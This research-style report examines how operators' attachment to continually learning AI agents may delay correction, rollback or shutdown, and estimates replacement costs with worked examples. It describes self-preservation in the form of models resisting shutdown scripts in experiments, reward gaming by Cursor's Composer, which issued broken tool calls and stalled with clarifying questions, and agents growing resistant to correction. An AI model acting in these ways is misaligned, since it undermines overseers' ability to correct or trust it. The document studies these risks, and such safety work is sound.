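# Operator attachment to continually learning AI agents as a barrier to shutdown and retraining

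## What a continually learning agent accumulates, and what it means to correct or retire it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by reading files, running commands, sending messages and acting on the results. Continual learning is learning that happens while a system is in use and persists across sessions. An agent that learns this way gradually comes to differ from every other copy of the same product. Its learned state is everything it has acquired in use that a fresh copy lacks, whether stored in text files, databases or the neural network itself.

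Operators sometimes have to correct such an agent, restore it to an earlier state or retire it, and most of these steps destroy some of what it has learned. If operators come to value the agent above its replacement cost, they may delay a correction they ought to make. A corrigible system is one that does not resist its own correction or shutdown. Research on corrigibility mostly examines resistance from the system itself, but in this case the resistance would come from its operators.

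### A year of use

Suppose a software team has worked for a year with Claude Code, a coding agent whose memory is documented in detail by its developer, Anthropic. Each session starts with an empty context window, which is the text the model can take in at once. Knowledge from earlier sessions carries over through standing instructions that people write and notes that the agent writes for itself. The notes cover the user's role and working preferences, corrections they gave, approaches they confirmed, ongoing work, deadlines, decisions, and where to find information outside the project. Claude Code takes these notes by default in sessions on a user's own machine.

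Claude Code doesn't record anything it could work out from the code, so a fresh copy could not recover most of the notes by reading the project. It deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes, so after a year a note may be the only remaining record of a correction that an engineer made and has since forgotten. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to these notes, and it opens the longer files when it needs them for a task.

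*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, counts past episodes, facts, preferences and learned procedures as persistent state, along with ledgers of unfinished tasks, permissions, login credentials and conditions that will trigger some action later. The agent's records also have to stay linked to its effects in the world, such as messages sent and payments made. A customer-support agent's state can therefore include things it hasn't learned, such as a half-finished refund. A fresh copy of the agent would lack that state, and the customer would still be waiting for the refund. An agent that resets between requests doesn't accumulate this kind of state, even if it runs all day.

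### Text memory and changing weights

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers usually fix the weights before releasing a model, so the model does not learn from its conversations. An agent built on such a frozen model can still learn if the surrounding software stores text and feeds the relevant parts back in later. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies a coding agent that uses feedback on its repairs to revise a skill written in plain language, then retrieves that skill for later tasks.

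Tablan and Taylor (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, measured how much this can add. Their system turns each episode into short rules, and they tested it with two frozen models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. On the first trial, the models did equally well with and without the learning system. Success then rose as the store of rules filled, but stayed flat for the versions that could only look things up in a fixed set of documents. Because the rules are in plain language, Tablan and Taylor could also test each model on the store that the other had built. Learned state in this form can therefore be kept when the underlying model is replaced.

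Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates the weights of its coding model, Composer, through reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle, which takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights to match, and tests the result. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version. For Tab, its model for suggesting code, Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. Customers share one Composer, so its weights don't hold a year of learning private to any one customer. Cursor is exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which would change that.

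How precisely an operator can correct what an agent has learned depends on where it is stored. As *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) explains, an operator can revise or delete a single entry in an external store. Once an experience has spread across the weights, tracing or deleting it is much harder. Further updates to the weights can also damage older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. An intermediate option is to save the network's internal working states. This leaves the weights unchanged, but only the original model can process the saved states, and people can hardly inspect them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights, whereas an operator can delete a harmful document.

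Text memory is widely used in late 2026. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting corrupted agent memory, describes persistent memory as a standard component of production-grade agents, and Claude Code has memory on by default. Agents whose weights change during use are much rarer. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, observed that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Ten months later, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, still described freezing weights before release as common practice. They listed ten properties a lifelong learner should have and knew of no published evaluation that shows all ten in one agent.

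Microsoft's Foundry platform falls in between. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026), it uses records of agents at work to propose changes to their instructions, skills and model, though the optimizer and the training options are still in preview. Attachment to a unique set of weights is therefore mostly a future problem, but operators could become attached to an agent with a year of text memory in products that people already run.

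### Five ways to intervene

An operator who finds a fault can choose among five measures, ranging roughly from mild to severe. A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a saved copy of a system's state.

| Measure | What happens | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent stops for a time; its files stay as they are | No stored state, but unsaved working context may go, and deadlines may pass |
| Edit | Someone deletes or rewrites particular notes, skills or permissions | Only those entries, if the state is text; weights allow no reliable equivalent |
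| Rollback | The agent returns to an earlier snapshot | Everything learned since the snapshot, good and bad |
| Retraining | New training changes the weights | All learning in the weights if training restarts from the original model; an unpredictable part of it otherwise |
| Retirement | The agent goes out of use for good | All further use of the learned state, even if the files survive |

The order is only approximate. Rolling back one day may disrupt the agent less than deleting a single procedure that half its work depends on. Retraining can leave text notes untouched, although a note that helped the old model may help the new one less. Editing can be incomplete, because information from a deleted record can remain in summaries that the software made from it. Ding and colleagues found rollback to be the rarest capability in the works they surveyed. None of the five can recall an email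 the agent has sent or reverse a payment it has made.

Retiring a faulty agent can mean losing what it learned, even though copying its text memory takes seconds, because a perfect copy also contains the fault. The operator wants to keep the year of learning without the bad part, which is possible only if someone can separate the two.

### Operators, users and developers

The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and can correct, stop or replace it. A user works or talks with the agent but may not be able to do these things. The developer trains the underlying model and decides when to withdraw it. One party can fill several roles. An independent programmer using Claude Code on a laptop is both user and operator, at least with respect to the agent's notes, and Cursor is both developer and operator of Composer.

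With continual learning, people in these roles may lack the knowledge the roles require. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that effectively guards its model against racial discrimination, a software company that adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent whose daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The insurance agent changed the system unintentionally and is poorly placed to notice, while the developer has the expertise but no longer controls what the model becomes. Wilf-Townsend is concerned with legal liability, but the same separation of control from expertise affects correction, since the person who would have to order a rollback may be the one least able to judge whether the system needs it.

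The distinction also matters when interpreting evidence about attachment, much of which concerns users of chatbots and robots. A user who grieves for a withdrawn chatbot is clearly attached to it, but did not have to decide whether to withdraw it. A company weighing a rollback may behave quite differently, though users can still pressure whoever decides.

### The claim in four links

The claim that learning agents will make people reluctant to correct them depends on four statements, and it fails if any one of them is false:

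1. The learned state is hard to reproduce.
2. Losing it is costly.
3. Operators value it above its replacement cost.
4. They therefore delay or refuse correction.

Replacement cost (R) is the real future cost of doing without the agent's learned state until a substitute catches up. Attachment (A) is the amount an operator adds to R because of past investment, ownership or an emotional bond. If H is the expected harm from leaving a fault uncorrected, an operator who counts only real costs corrects the agent when H > R, while an attached operator waits until H > R + A. Suppose R is $40,000 and A is $20,000. The attached operator would leave a fault with an expected harm of $50,000 uncorrected, although correcting it would save $10,000. If the expected harm were $30,000, leaving the agent alone would be the right decision, so reluctance to correct it would not be a sign of bias.

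Delay alone is therefore weak evidence of attachment. The operator may be right about R. The operator may also ignore harm to outsiders, and so correct the agent too late without being attached to it.

Measurements of how quickly a reset agent catches up bear on the first and second links. Experiments on sunk costs and ownership, and studies of people with robots, mainly concern the third. Testing the fourth requires cases in which someone with the power to correct a system refrained from doing so. These are scarcer, because the record of withdrawn chatbots consists largely of users' reactions. No known study follows a group of operators through all four links.

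### Why delay matters more when the agent learns

Safety testing before release assumes that people will use the same model that evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that continual learning breaks this assumption. A test result for a model with frozen weights holds until the next version, but when weights change during use, people end up using a series of models different from the one evaluators tested.

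Its example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its tests and then learns for six months from what users accept, reject and correct. It becomes better at exploiting vulnerabilities because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. Users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have honest purposes, so updates that favour user satisfaction gradually make it refuse less. CodeBot may also become more cautious in exchanges that resemble a test than in ordinary use, and all of these changes can happen without an attacker.

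Cursor has met milder versions of the problem in practice. Its training process at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor caught the second habit through monitoring and changed its training rules in both cases. These failures affected usefulness more than safety, and they arose at a firm that replaces its model several times a day and has little reason to become attached to any one version.

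The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sets text memory aside because it leaves the weights unchanged, but that exemption looks too generous. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary use, with no attacker, makes agents with memory less safe over time. On one mailbox from the energy company Enron, violations increased for agents with and without memory as the emails themselves grew more sensitive, so a simple count of violations would be misleading. The researchers instead saved the agent's memory after different amounts of use and ran the same test inputs with each snapshot and with no memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved.

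Across eight memory designs for office assistants, the rate of such violations tended to rise as memory accumulated. In a separate test for leaked credentials, the rate also rose in agents that work directly on a user's computer. The main test set deliberately favoured inputs that had caused trouble in a pilot run, so its rates are a poor guide to how often violations occur in everyday use. With randomly chosen inputs, the rates were lower but still rose as memory accumulated.

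In one illustration, an assistant at a medical practice stores notes on one diabetic patient and months later uses them in a reply to another. Each note was appropriate to keep, which makes the fault hard to edit out. Seth Herd, in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), raises the same difficulty about beliefs. An agent that can remember where to file reports can also store the conclusion that AI agents are a kind of person, which would change how it applies its rules about people. Herd doubts that anyone can neatly block such learning while keeping the useful kind.

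Waiting can increase both sides of the comparison. Another month of use adds records worth keeping, which raises R, and may move the agent further from its tested behaviour, which raises H. Sometimes there is a remedy other than deletion. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that inspects retrieved notes before the model answers, and it caught about 97 to 98 percent of the violations on inputs not used to develop it. An operator warned this way could withhold the notes for that answer and leave the store intact.

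## The theoretical case for keeping agents easy to replace

Some design choices that make an AI agent easy to correct also leave its operator with less to lose by correcting it. Most of the theory, though, focuses on the agent's own incentives.

### Corrigibility and the agent's incentives

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, begin with an agent that maximises a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how well they meet the agent's goal. Such an agent usually has a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it can score higher by continuing to run. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, since an agent pursuing some other goal would do worse by the present one. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction despite these incentives, and they list four conditions:

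1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

They then try to write a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button. Suppose the agent earns points for its ordinary task until someone presses the button, and points for shutting down after that. If shutting down earns too few points, the agent will give up some points to keep people away from the button. If it earns too many, the agent will try to make someone press the button, perhaps by doing harm on purpose.

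A more refined scheme compensates the agent so that it expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. This removes the simple incentives to interfere but creates stranger ones. If a coin toss earns the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, an agent that just watches expects 5 points. But if it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, an unpressed button always means heads, so the compensation for a pressed button rises to 10 and the agent expects 10 points either way. The scheme also gives the agent no reason to accept even a tiny loss to make the machines it builds obey the button. Soares and colleagues left the problem open.

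*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to modify nearly any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. The agent can refuse an update without penalty, so it has no reason to try to prevent one in other ways. Its reward for each action is the score it would expect if it refused updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent therefore does best by carrying out its task as before and accepting the update. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, this does not reduce performance. In a test with language models, a version written into the prompt sharply reduced how often the models obscured their reasoning to keep a monitor from shutting them down.

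Researchers disagree about how much agents themselves would resist shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that existing evidence falls well short of showing that agents would resist when a catastrophe was at stake. In the most thorough experiment Thorstad reviews, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting once researchers explained exactly how to comply.

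Even if Hudson's construction works perfectly and the agent accepts any update that arrives through the proper channel, the operator still has to send one. The four conditions constrain only the agent's behaviour, so an agent could satisfy them all for years while an operator who knows about a serious fault puts off dealing with it.

The ban on manipulation comes closest to covering attachment. An agent would violate it by trying to make an engineer fond of it so that she would leave it running. But she may also grow attached to an agent that has simply served her well, by remembering her preferences and saving her hours each week. Hudson notes that the construction does not strictly discourage actions that prevent updates without any loss to the agent. Doing good work could be such an action if it makes the operator reluctant to send an update.

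Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, add a requirement that, as Hudson summarises it, the agent must keep a human informed enough to request shutdown when that would be beneficial. This helps an operator who doesn't know about a fault, but not one who knows and still won't request shutdown.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model the person as well as the machine. A robot is considering an action worth *u* to a human, where a negative *u* means harm. The human knows *u* and the robot does not, but the robot's only aim is to do well by the human. It has three possible moves:

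- It can act immediately, which gives the human *u*.
- It can switch itself off, which gives the human 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, for a value of *u*, or presses the off switch, for a value of 0.

Suppose the robot thinks *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Acting immediately is worth 0 on average, because the good and bad outcomes cancel, and switching itself off is also worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when *u* is positive and stops it when *u* is negative. Half the time the human gets a positive value averaging 0.5, and the other half the human gets 0, so waiting is worth 0.25 on average.

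The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks *u* could be either positive or negative. This is because the human's decision gives the robot information about whether the action is good. The robot has an incentive to keep its off switch because it is uncertain what the human wants and assumes the human knows.

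That trust is a strong assumption, so they also consider a human who makes mistakes. This human is more likely to allow an action the better it is, and errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best move is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(*u*)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(*u*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *u*, π′ is its slope, E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows when the robot is more uncertain and when the human's choices track *u* more closely. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. When Δ is negative, a robot that expects the action to be good carries it out without asking, and one that expects it to be bad switches itself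 off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the child is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. A robot that is less sure of its judgement than the evidence warrants defers more readily but is less useful, so developers can't simply make robots as uncertain as possible.

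### An attached human at the switch

Unlike the toddler, who could make either kind of error, an attached operator allows some harmful actions but never stops a useful one. The game is simple to extend to this case, but the extension is not in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper, and its numbers are illustrative.

Let *u* again be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and suppose the human presses the switch only when *u* is below −*b*. A larger *b* means a stronger attachment. In the correction rule H > R + A, leaving the agent alone is worth R − H, which corresponds to *u*, and *b* corresponds to the attachment A. The human now allows every action between −*b* and 1, so the expected value of asking is

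½ ∫ *u* d*u*, taken from −*b* to 1, = (1 − *b*²)/4

| Attachment *b* | Harmful actions the human allows | Expected value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 |

Mild attachment does little damage because the harmful actions it leads the human to allow are only slightly harmful. At *b* = 0.4 the human allows 40 percent of harmful actions, but the value of asking falls by only 16 percent. The loss grows with the square of *b*, so doubling the attachment quadruples the loss. At *b* = 1 the human never presses the switch, so asking has no value.

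If the action is more likely to be harmful than helpful, attachment can make asking do more harm than good. If *u* is uniformly distributed between −1 and 0.5, asking is worth (0.25 − *b*²)/3, which is negative when the attachment *b* exceeds 0.5. A robot with an accurate estimate of its human's attachment would then serve her better by switching itself off. Soares and colleagues would object, because they want an agent to have no incentive to cause its own shutdown. Thorstad drops that requirement because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it.

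Attachment also distorts what an agent can learn from approval. In the original example, with *u* between −1 and 1, the actions an unattached human allows are worth 0.5 on average. At *b* = 0.4 the average is 0.3, and some of the allowed actions do harm. An agent that treats permission as proof of value will overrate its work, and if it learns continually, it may store the harmful actions as approved.

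The model covers a single decision and treats *b* as fixed, but *b* might grow as an operator spends more time with an agent. No known study has measured *b* for people who run AI agents.

### Goals that drift after release

Leaving an agent uncorrected is riskier if its goals can change in the meantime. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay, describes several ways they could change. For example, developers choose training data carefully to avoid teaching a model bad habits, but an agent that keeps learning during deployment learns from whatever its work rewards. The essay compares this to how people may become less honest about their time if they bill by the hour, or more manipulative if they work in sales.

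Reflection is another possible route. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where those aims conflict, and may resolve the conflict by ranking one aim above the others. A continually learning agent can keep that ranking, and if many agents share a memory store, it can spread to all of them.

Continual learning also removes what the essay calls the last-mover advantage of safety work, because that work no longer comes after the model has finished learning. A developer may filter dangerous material out of the training data, but the agent may still encounter it at work, perhaps because a malicious user supplies it one piece at a time. Before release, evaluators could test the agent with a large invented memory store, but they would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work.

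These risks are worst when an agent's updates are unbounded and opaque. Updates are bounded if they keep the agent close to the version that evaluators tested, rather than letting it drift arbitrarily far. They are legible if people can read and check them, as with notes in plain language. Most changes to weights are opaque, meaning that they are hard to interpret. Boundedness and legibility are both matters of degree.

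These properties also affect how much an operator loses by replacing an agent. An operator can copy legible notes into a new agent and leave out the bad ones. Bounded updates limit how far the agent can depart from a version that still exists, and therefore how much would be lost by returning to it. The essay acknowledges that legible text has a disadvantage, because an agent that stores everything it has learned in files could more easily copy itself elsewhere.

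Drift can also make gentler corrections stop working. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) calls a system's continuing ability to learn from correction "teachability". The paper describes an agent that learns from task reward and human feedback, and gradually modifies itself to give the feedback less weight. Its work stays good or even improves, so tests of its behaviour don't detect the change, but each correction changes it less than the one before.

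Wang and colleagues focus mainly on agents that can rewrite their own learning process, and their experiment is small and artificial. They point to a related effect in ordinary neural networks, which can lose the ability to learn from new experience after long training. If feedback stops working on an agent, the operator can only roll it back, retrain it from the original model, or retire it. These options destroy more of what the agent has learned than other interventions would, so an attached operator would be especially reluctant to use them.

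The main argument against bounded updates is that they may exclude the most valuable learning. The essay quotes Steven Byrnes, who argues that an AI could not build whole new fields of knowledge, as humanity has over thousands of years, through its context window alone. He thinks it would have to keep changing its weights. The essay acknowledges that mathematics or cancer research might require unbounded updates, but says bounded, legible ones could plausibly automate most office work. In that case, an insurer or a software firm would lose little by insisting on bounded updates. Competition could still push developers toward unbounded updates, especially if freely available agents that use them turned out to be much more capable.

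### Services that are easy to replace

Eric Drexler would go further and separate learning from use altogether. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that people can get everything they want from advanced AI through a wide range of services, such as translating a book or designing a spacecraft, without building a single self-improving agent. Learning and competence go together in humans but need not in software, so a developer can release each version as a fixed product. Drexler compares such a product to a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories but can still solve problems.

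Improvement then comes from pooled experience. Many copies of a system do the work, and a central team trains the next version on their combined experience and tests it before release. A thousand copies gather as much experience in one day as a single copy would in almost three years. The copies also share the cost of training. When a new error appears in one copy, the team can correct it in all the others. Drexler gives the example of a self-driving car, which couldn't compete with a fleet if it learned only from its own trips.

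Drexler also lists ways to limit what a system retains, including restarting it from a checkpoint. Most practical tasks are limited in scope and duration, and a system built for such a task gains nothing by preserving itself. Google's translation system, for example, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. An operator would also have little reason to protect a particular copy, since any lessons worth keeping would already be in the next version.

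Cursor's Composer, which all its customers share, partly fits this description. Agents with their own text memory don't, and they learn things that Drexler's design gives up. Much of what an agent learns in a year at one company, such as which client dislikes phone calls or why the team abandoned a database, is useless elsewhere, and some of it is confidential. Pooling doesn't help with this kind of knowledge, even though Tablan and Taylor found that local learning can improve an agent's work.

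Operators may therefore want agents that learn locally even if fixed services would be safer. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a related worry from Nick Bostrom and Gwern that people will find it hard to resist giving specialised tools more general abilities, especially when competing with one another. Developments since 2019 support this, as companies now build products for many different tasks on the same general-purpose models. Drexler saw no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and expected people to build general agents unless someone actively prevented it.

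An agent can learn locally and still be easy to replace if what it learns is stored outside the model, like the plain-language rules in Tablan and Taylor's study. An organisation that keeps such rules in its own records can replace the agent and give the rules to its successor. This works less well for skills that nobody has put into words, and someone still has to remove the bad rules.

### When a rollback removes caution

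Easy replacement can also make an agent more dangerous. Suppose an agent at a medical practice sends a patient's details to the wrong person in March. Staff correct it, and it learns to check the recipient. In June the practice finds an unrelated fault and restores a snapshot from February, which removes the fault but also the habit of checking recipients. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* counts fast correction during use among the benefits of continual learning, and a rollback would undo any such corrections made since the snapshot.

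An operator who hesitates for this reason may be thinking clearly. The replacement cost R includes both the expected harm from old faults that return and the money needed to rebuild what the agent had learned. If leaving the June fault alone would cause $30,000 in expected harm, and the old mistake would cause $35,000 before anyone corrected it again, the practice should look for another remedy.

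The objection is weaker when the operator records corrections outside the agent. The practice could restore the February snapshot, apply the March correction again, and test for both faults before putting the agent back to work. It can pause the agent while staff decide, so neither fault does harm.

### A right to survive

Operators may also hesitate to shut down or retrain an agent because they believe it has interests of its own. Yoshua Bengio and Eric Elmoznino warn in their *Science* article *Illusions of AI consciousness* (2025) about what could happen if people come to see AI systems as conscious. *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, a commentary that quotes the article's central passages, shows that they have two dangers in mind.

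One danger is that people give AI systems the goal of preserving themselves. A sufficiently intelligent system with that goal would anticipate that humans might switch it off, and could try to control or eliminate them. Soares and colleagues studied this problem, but here people would have created the incentive deliberately.

The other danger arises even with a fully corrigible agent. If AI systems had a right to survival, an operator might not be able to legally shut down a dangerous class of them. Bengio and Elmoznino compare this with nuclear disarmament, which is difficult even though nobody claims that the bombs have a right to be maintained. In the off-switch game, such a right would work like a large *b* set by law, and it would bind even operators who felt no attachment. Bengio and Elmoznino recommend building AI systems that seem and function more like tools and less like conscious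 agents, at least until society knows how to deal with these problems.

Continual learning could make it seem more reasonable to give AI agents a right to survive. No other copy of a continually learning agent has the same memories, so deleting the agent or rolling it back destroys something unique. This makes the agent look more like an individual, and people might be more willing to grant it rights, even though its uniqueness doesn't show that it is conscious or that the loss matters to it.

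The best reply to Bengio and Elmoznino is that some AI systems might really have interests. If they do, the commentary argues, refusing them any protection could be severe mistreatment and could make a misaligned system less willing to cooperate with people. It proposes a standard of proportionality, like the one for self-defence or quarantine. In self-defence, for example, killing someone is wrong if the threat is minor or could be stopped without killing. The commentary still supports building more tool-like systems, partly because applying this standard to powerful agents would leave a smaller margin for safety.

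Proportionality would restrict shutdown less than a general right to survive. Unlike a person, an AI system can be stopped completely while its operator keeps its files, as Anthropic has committed to do with the weights of models it retires. A right not to be deleted would let operators switch off a dangerous agent at once, or roll it back if they kept a copy of the later state, while a right to go on running would prevent both.

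## What an operator actually loses in a rollback

Telling attachment from justified reluctance takes an estimate of the replacement cost R that doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the agent.

### The decision rule

The simple rule H > R leaves out the cost of the rollback itself. Someone has to restore the snapshot, test the agent and redo interrupted work. If C is the cost of that operation, the operator should roll back when

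H > R + C

Here H counts only the harm that the rollback would avert, so it is zero if the fault survives.

Past spending is not part of the loss. If a company paid $30,000 to set up its agent, that money is gone whether or not the company restores a snapshot. If it would have to pay for any part of the setup again, R includes that future cost.

### A worked example

Suppose a wholesaler runs an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. A fresh copy could do the job, but the agent improves as it learns how each supplier works. Its advantage over a fresh copy grows steadily from nothing to $400 a day over 60 days, then stays there. On day 30, staff discover that the agent no longer checks when a supplier's bank details change. They put the chance that a fraudster exploits this at 2 percent and the loss at $200,000, so H is $4,000. They can't find the notes that caused the fault, but they have a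 snapshot from day 18, before it appeared.

By day 30 the agent's advantage is $200 a day. If staff wipe its memory, then for the next 30 days it runs $200 a day behind where it would have been, which costs $6,000. Without the wipe, the agent would have stopped improving by then, so the wiped agent catches up over another 30 days, at an average cost of $100 a day. The wipe therefore costs $9,000 in lost learning.

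Restoring the snapshot puts the agent only 12 days behind. It loses $80 a day for 30 days and then catches up over 12 more, for a total of $2,880. In general,

R = g · d · (m + d/2)

where g is the daily growth in the advantage (about $6.67), d is the number of days of learning lost, and m is the number of days until the agent would have stopped improving.

If the operation costs $500, the rollback costs $3,380 in all and is worth doing. The wipe costs $9,500 and is not.

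Suppose the manager values the learned state at twice its replacement cost, a ratio like those found in experiments on ownership. The rollback then seems to cost $6,260, so the manager refuses it and loses $620 on average. If the expected harm were $6,000, the manager would still refuse, and the mistake would cost $2,620. The manager also refuses the wipe, as would someone with no attachment.

An operator can easily overestimate R without being attached to the agent. Multiplying 30 lost days by $400 gives a loss of $12,000 for the wipe, but that includes $3,000 of benefit that the agent delivered in its first month, which a wipe doesn't undo.

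The loss also depends on the agent's age. By day 90 the agent has stopped improving, and wiping it would cost $12,000. Returning to the version from day 78 would cost little more than the $500, because that version works just as well as the current one. A real agent would also lose 12 days of notes on current work, but an operator still has more reason to resist wiping a mature agent than rolling it back two weeks.

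### When the fault is older than the snapshot

If the agent instead picked up the fault on day 10, the snapshot from day 18 contains it, and staff have to go back to one from day 6.

| Restore point | Learning lost | Total cost | Expected harm averted | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 18, without the fault | $2,880 | $3,380 | $4,000 | Yes |
| Day 18, with the fault | $2,880 | $3,380 | $0 | No |
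| Day 6, without the fault | $6,720 | $7,220 | $4,000 | No |
| Full wipe | $9,000 | $9,500 | $4,000 | No |

Restoring the older snapshot, which is twice as far back, costs more than twice as much because the agent takes longer to catch up. No rollback is now worth the cost, so the wholesaler should look for a cheaper remedy, such as having a person approve every change of bank details.

Often nobody knows when a fault began, so a snapshot may already contain it. The expected harm averted by restoring the snapshot is then $4,000 multiplied by the chance that it is clean. Staff would need to be at least 85 percent sure that the day-18 snapshot is clean to justify restoring it, so an operator who wants to investigate first may be acting sensibly.

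### Comparing an agent with a wiped copy

The $400 a day figure is invented, and a real operator would have to measure it. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) recommends comparing the agent with an identical version whose memory is wiped between tasks, and tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in. The comparison is useful because an agent that completes 95 percent of its tasks might do just as well without its memory.

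Several benchmarks make similar comparisons. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) ran five agents on the same research tasks, both with state carried over from earlier tasks and with a reset before each one. Each agent reached good solutions sooner, on average, when it kept its state. The effect on final results varied widely between agents and kinds of task. In artificial task sequences, several agents gained more on later tasks, as the wholesaler's agent does.

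Without saved state, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did best. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained so much from its saved state that it nearly caught up with them. An operator with a weaker model might therefore replace much of what a wipe destroys by switching to a stronger one. R would then be only the cost of the switch.

Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* has 301 tasks in six sequences, and its gain score separates what an agent learned from what the model could already do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gain of 0.241 when it kept its earlier work in the context window, at an average cost of $30.43, and the same gain within Claude Code, at $38.60. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, which summarises the benchmark, reports that keeping earlier work in context beat dedicated memory products. If so, an operator who still has the history can restore much of an agent's learning by giving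 that history to a fresh copy.

The value of a memory also depends heavily on what the agent chose to store. In the Continual-ARC benchmark, small grid puzzles return after a break with new inputs, so a stored method can help but a stored answer is useless. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a commentary on the benchmark, reports that three agent frameworks running GPT-6 Luna saved almost nothing when left to decide for themselves what to keep. One loaded its stored skills almost every time a puzzle returned, but the skills contained only general advice. Another never created its long-term store in 600 sessions.

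The same frameworks did much better when researchers told them to keep one runnable program per puzzle, saving between 17 and 62 percent of the budget that learning could have saved. But an agent must also be able to find what it stored. Lorica describes a framework that had a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected only six memory entries before seeing each task. Those entries included the right rule in 40 of the 154 cases where a puzzle returned and its rule was available.

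Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) also found that the benefit depends on the task. A Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), gives results for Claude Opus 5 on 25 questions about company documents. The model met 53 percent of the grading criteria with search alone and 61 percent when it also had a wiki built from the documents. On a task that mostly needed one document at a time, the wiki made no clear difference. Losing such a wiki would be expensive but reversible, since the company could pay to rebuild it from the same documents.

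The size of a memory is a poor guide to its value. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anthropic's tests with the game *Pokémon Red*. The older model Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files and earned one badge, while Claude Fable 5 kept nine files, mostly plans and tested rules, and earned four. Fable 5 is a much stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. But it shows that an agent can accumulate hundreds of notes without getting far, and an operator who judges a year of learning by its size could badly overestimate R.

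### When memory is worse than nothing

Learned state can have negative value. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TEPA* with an agent that had to choose a tool for each task and could remember which tools had worked. Partway through, the right choice changed without warning. They ran 50 sequences of 160 tasks.

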